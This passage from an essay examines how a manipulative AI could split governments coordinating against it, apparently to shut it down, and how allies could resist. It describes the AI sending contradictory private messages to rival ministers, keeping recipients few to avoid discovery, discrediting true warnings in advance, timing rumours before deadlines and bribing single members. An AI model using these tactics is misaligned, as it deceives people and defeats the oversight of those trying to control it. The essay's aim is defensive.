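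A message to one person is much harder to answer. An AI could tell a French minister that Germany was about to make a separate deal and tell a German minister that France had doubts about inspections. Each might keep quiet to avoid offending the other. Neither would have a copy of the other's message, and they might never find out why their meetings had become cold.

Tailoring alone may not make such messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 wrote for particular people were no more persuasive overall than its general ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result. But private messages can still be more useful to the AI, because they let it tell two groups contradictory things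 without either group noticing.

The more people a manipulative AI writes to, the more likely it is to be discovered. Suppose each recipient has a 5 percent chance of showing the message to the ally it accuses. If the AI writes to 50 people, the chance that at least one does so is 92 percent. If it writes to three, the chance is 14 percent. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would therefore do better to write to a few people whose suspicions mattered than to a whole country.

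A manipulative AI could also undermine the warning. If governments expected an AI to spread rumours about their partners, the AI could tell them that the next accusation they heard would be fake. A true report of cheating would then look like manipulation. Inoculation can protect any belief, including a false one, so it matters a great deal who gives the warning. Rival governments would more easily trust a warning they had written together before any particular accusation arose.

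### What an alliance could do besides warn

Allies could agree beforehand on how to check a rumour. Each could, for example, name a contact the others can reach at any hour, and promise not to act on an accusation until the two sides had spoken. They would need a way to talk that the AI couldn't read or imitate, which might mean sending someone in person. In Kenya's Tana Delta, where rival communities had killed well over a hundred people in 2012 and 2013, a Canadian nonprofit called the Sentinel Project set up a roughly similar service. Residents reported rumours by phone, local volunteers looked into them, and the service sent back what it had found. There is better evidence that people used the service than that it prevented violence.

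Checking a rumour of betrayal is usually worth the delay. Suppose a government would suffer 2 units of harm from reacting a day late to a real betrayal, and 50 from leaving the alliance over a false rumour. Waiting to check is better unless the government is at least 96 percent sure that the rumour is true. An AI could try to make waiting more harmful by releasing the rumour an hour before a deadline, so the alliance shouldn't schedule its decisions for the last possible moment.

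Members could also promise to disclose any separate offer from the AI. A small bribe to one member can destroy a much larger joint gain, so the others need to know about an offer in time to respond. The rule should punish members for hiding an offer, but never for receiving one. Otherwise the AI could discredit a loyal member by making it an offer and leaking the news. A member that intended to accept would have good reason to stay silent, so disclosure would mainly protect members that wanted to remain loyal but feared that the others were already bargaining.

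Neither measure would do much for a member with a good reason to leave. The alliance would have to address that reason, ideally before a crisis, when no single member could extract concessions from the others by threatening to leave. Governments could promise an income to workers who would suffer from a shutdown, or give people time to say goodbye to an AI companion and let them keep their conversations. The United States and China would each need a way to verify that the other had stopped.

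All of this requires some people to give up money or power, and they may prefer to issue a warning instead. Some grievances also have no settlement that everyone would accept. But a partial settlement can still help if it gives each group more to lose by walking out, because an AI would then have to offer the worker more than a reminder that his employer doesn't care about him.
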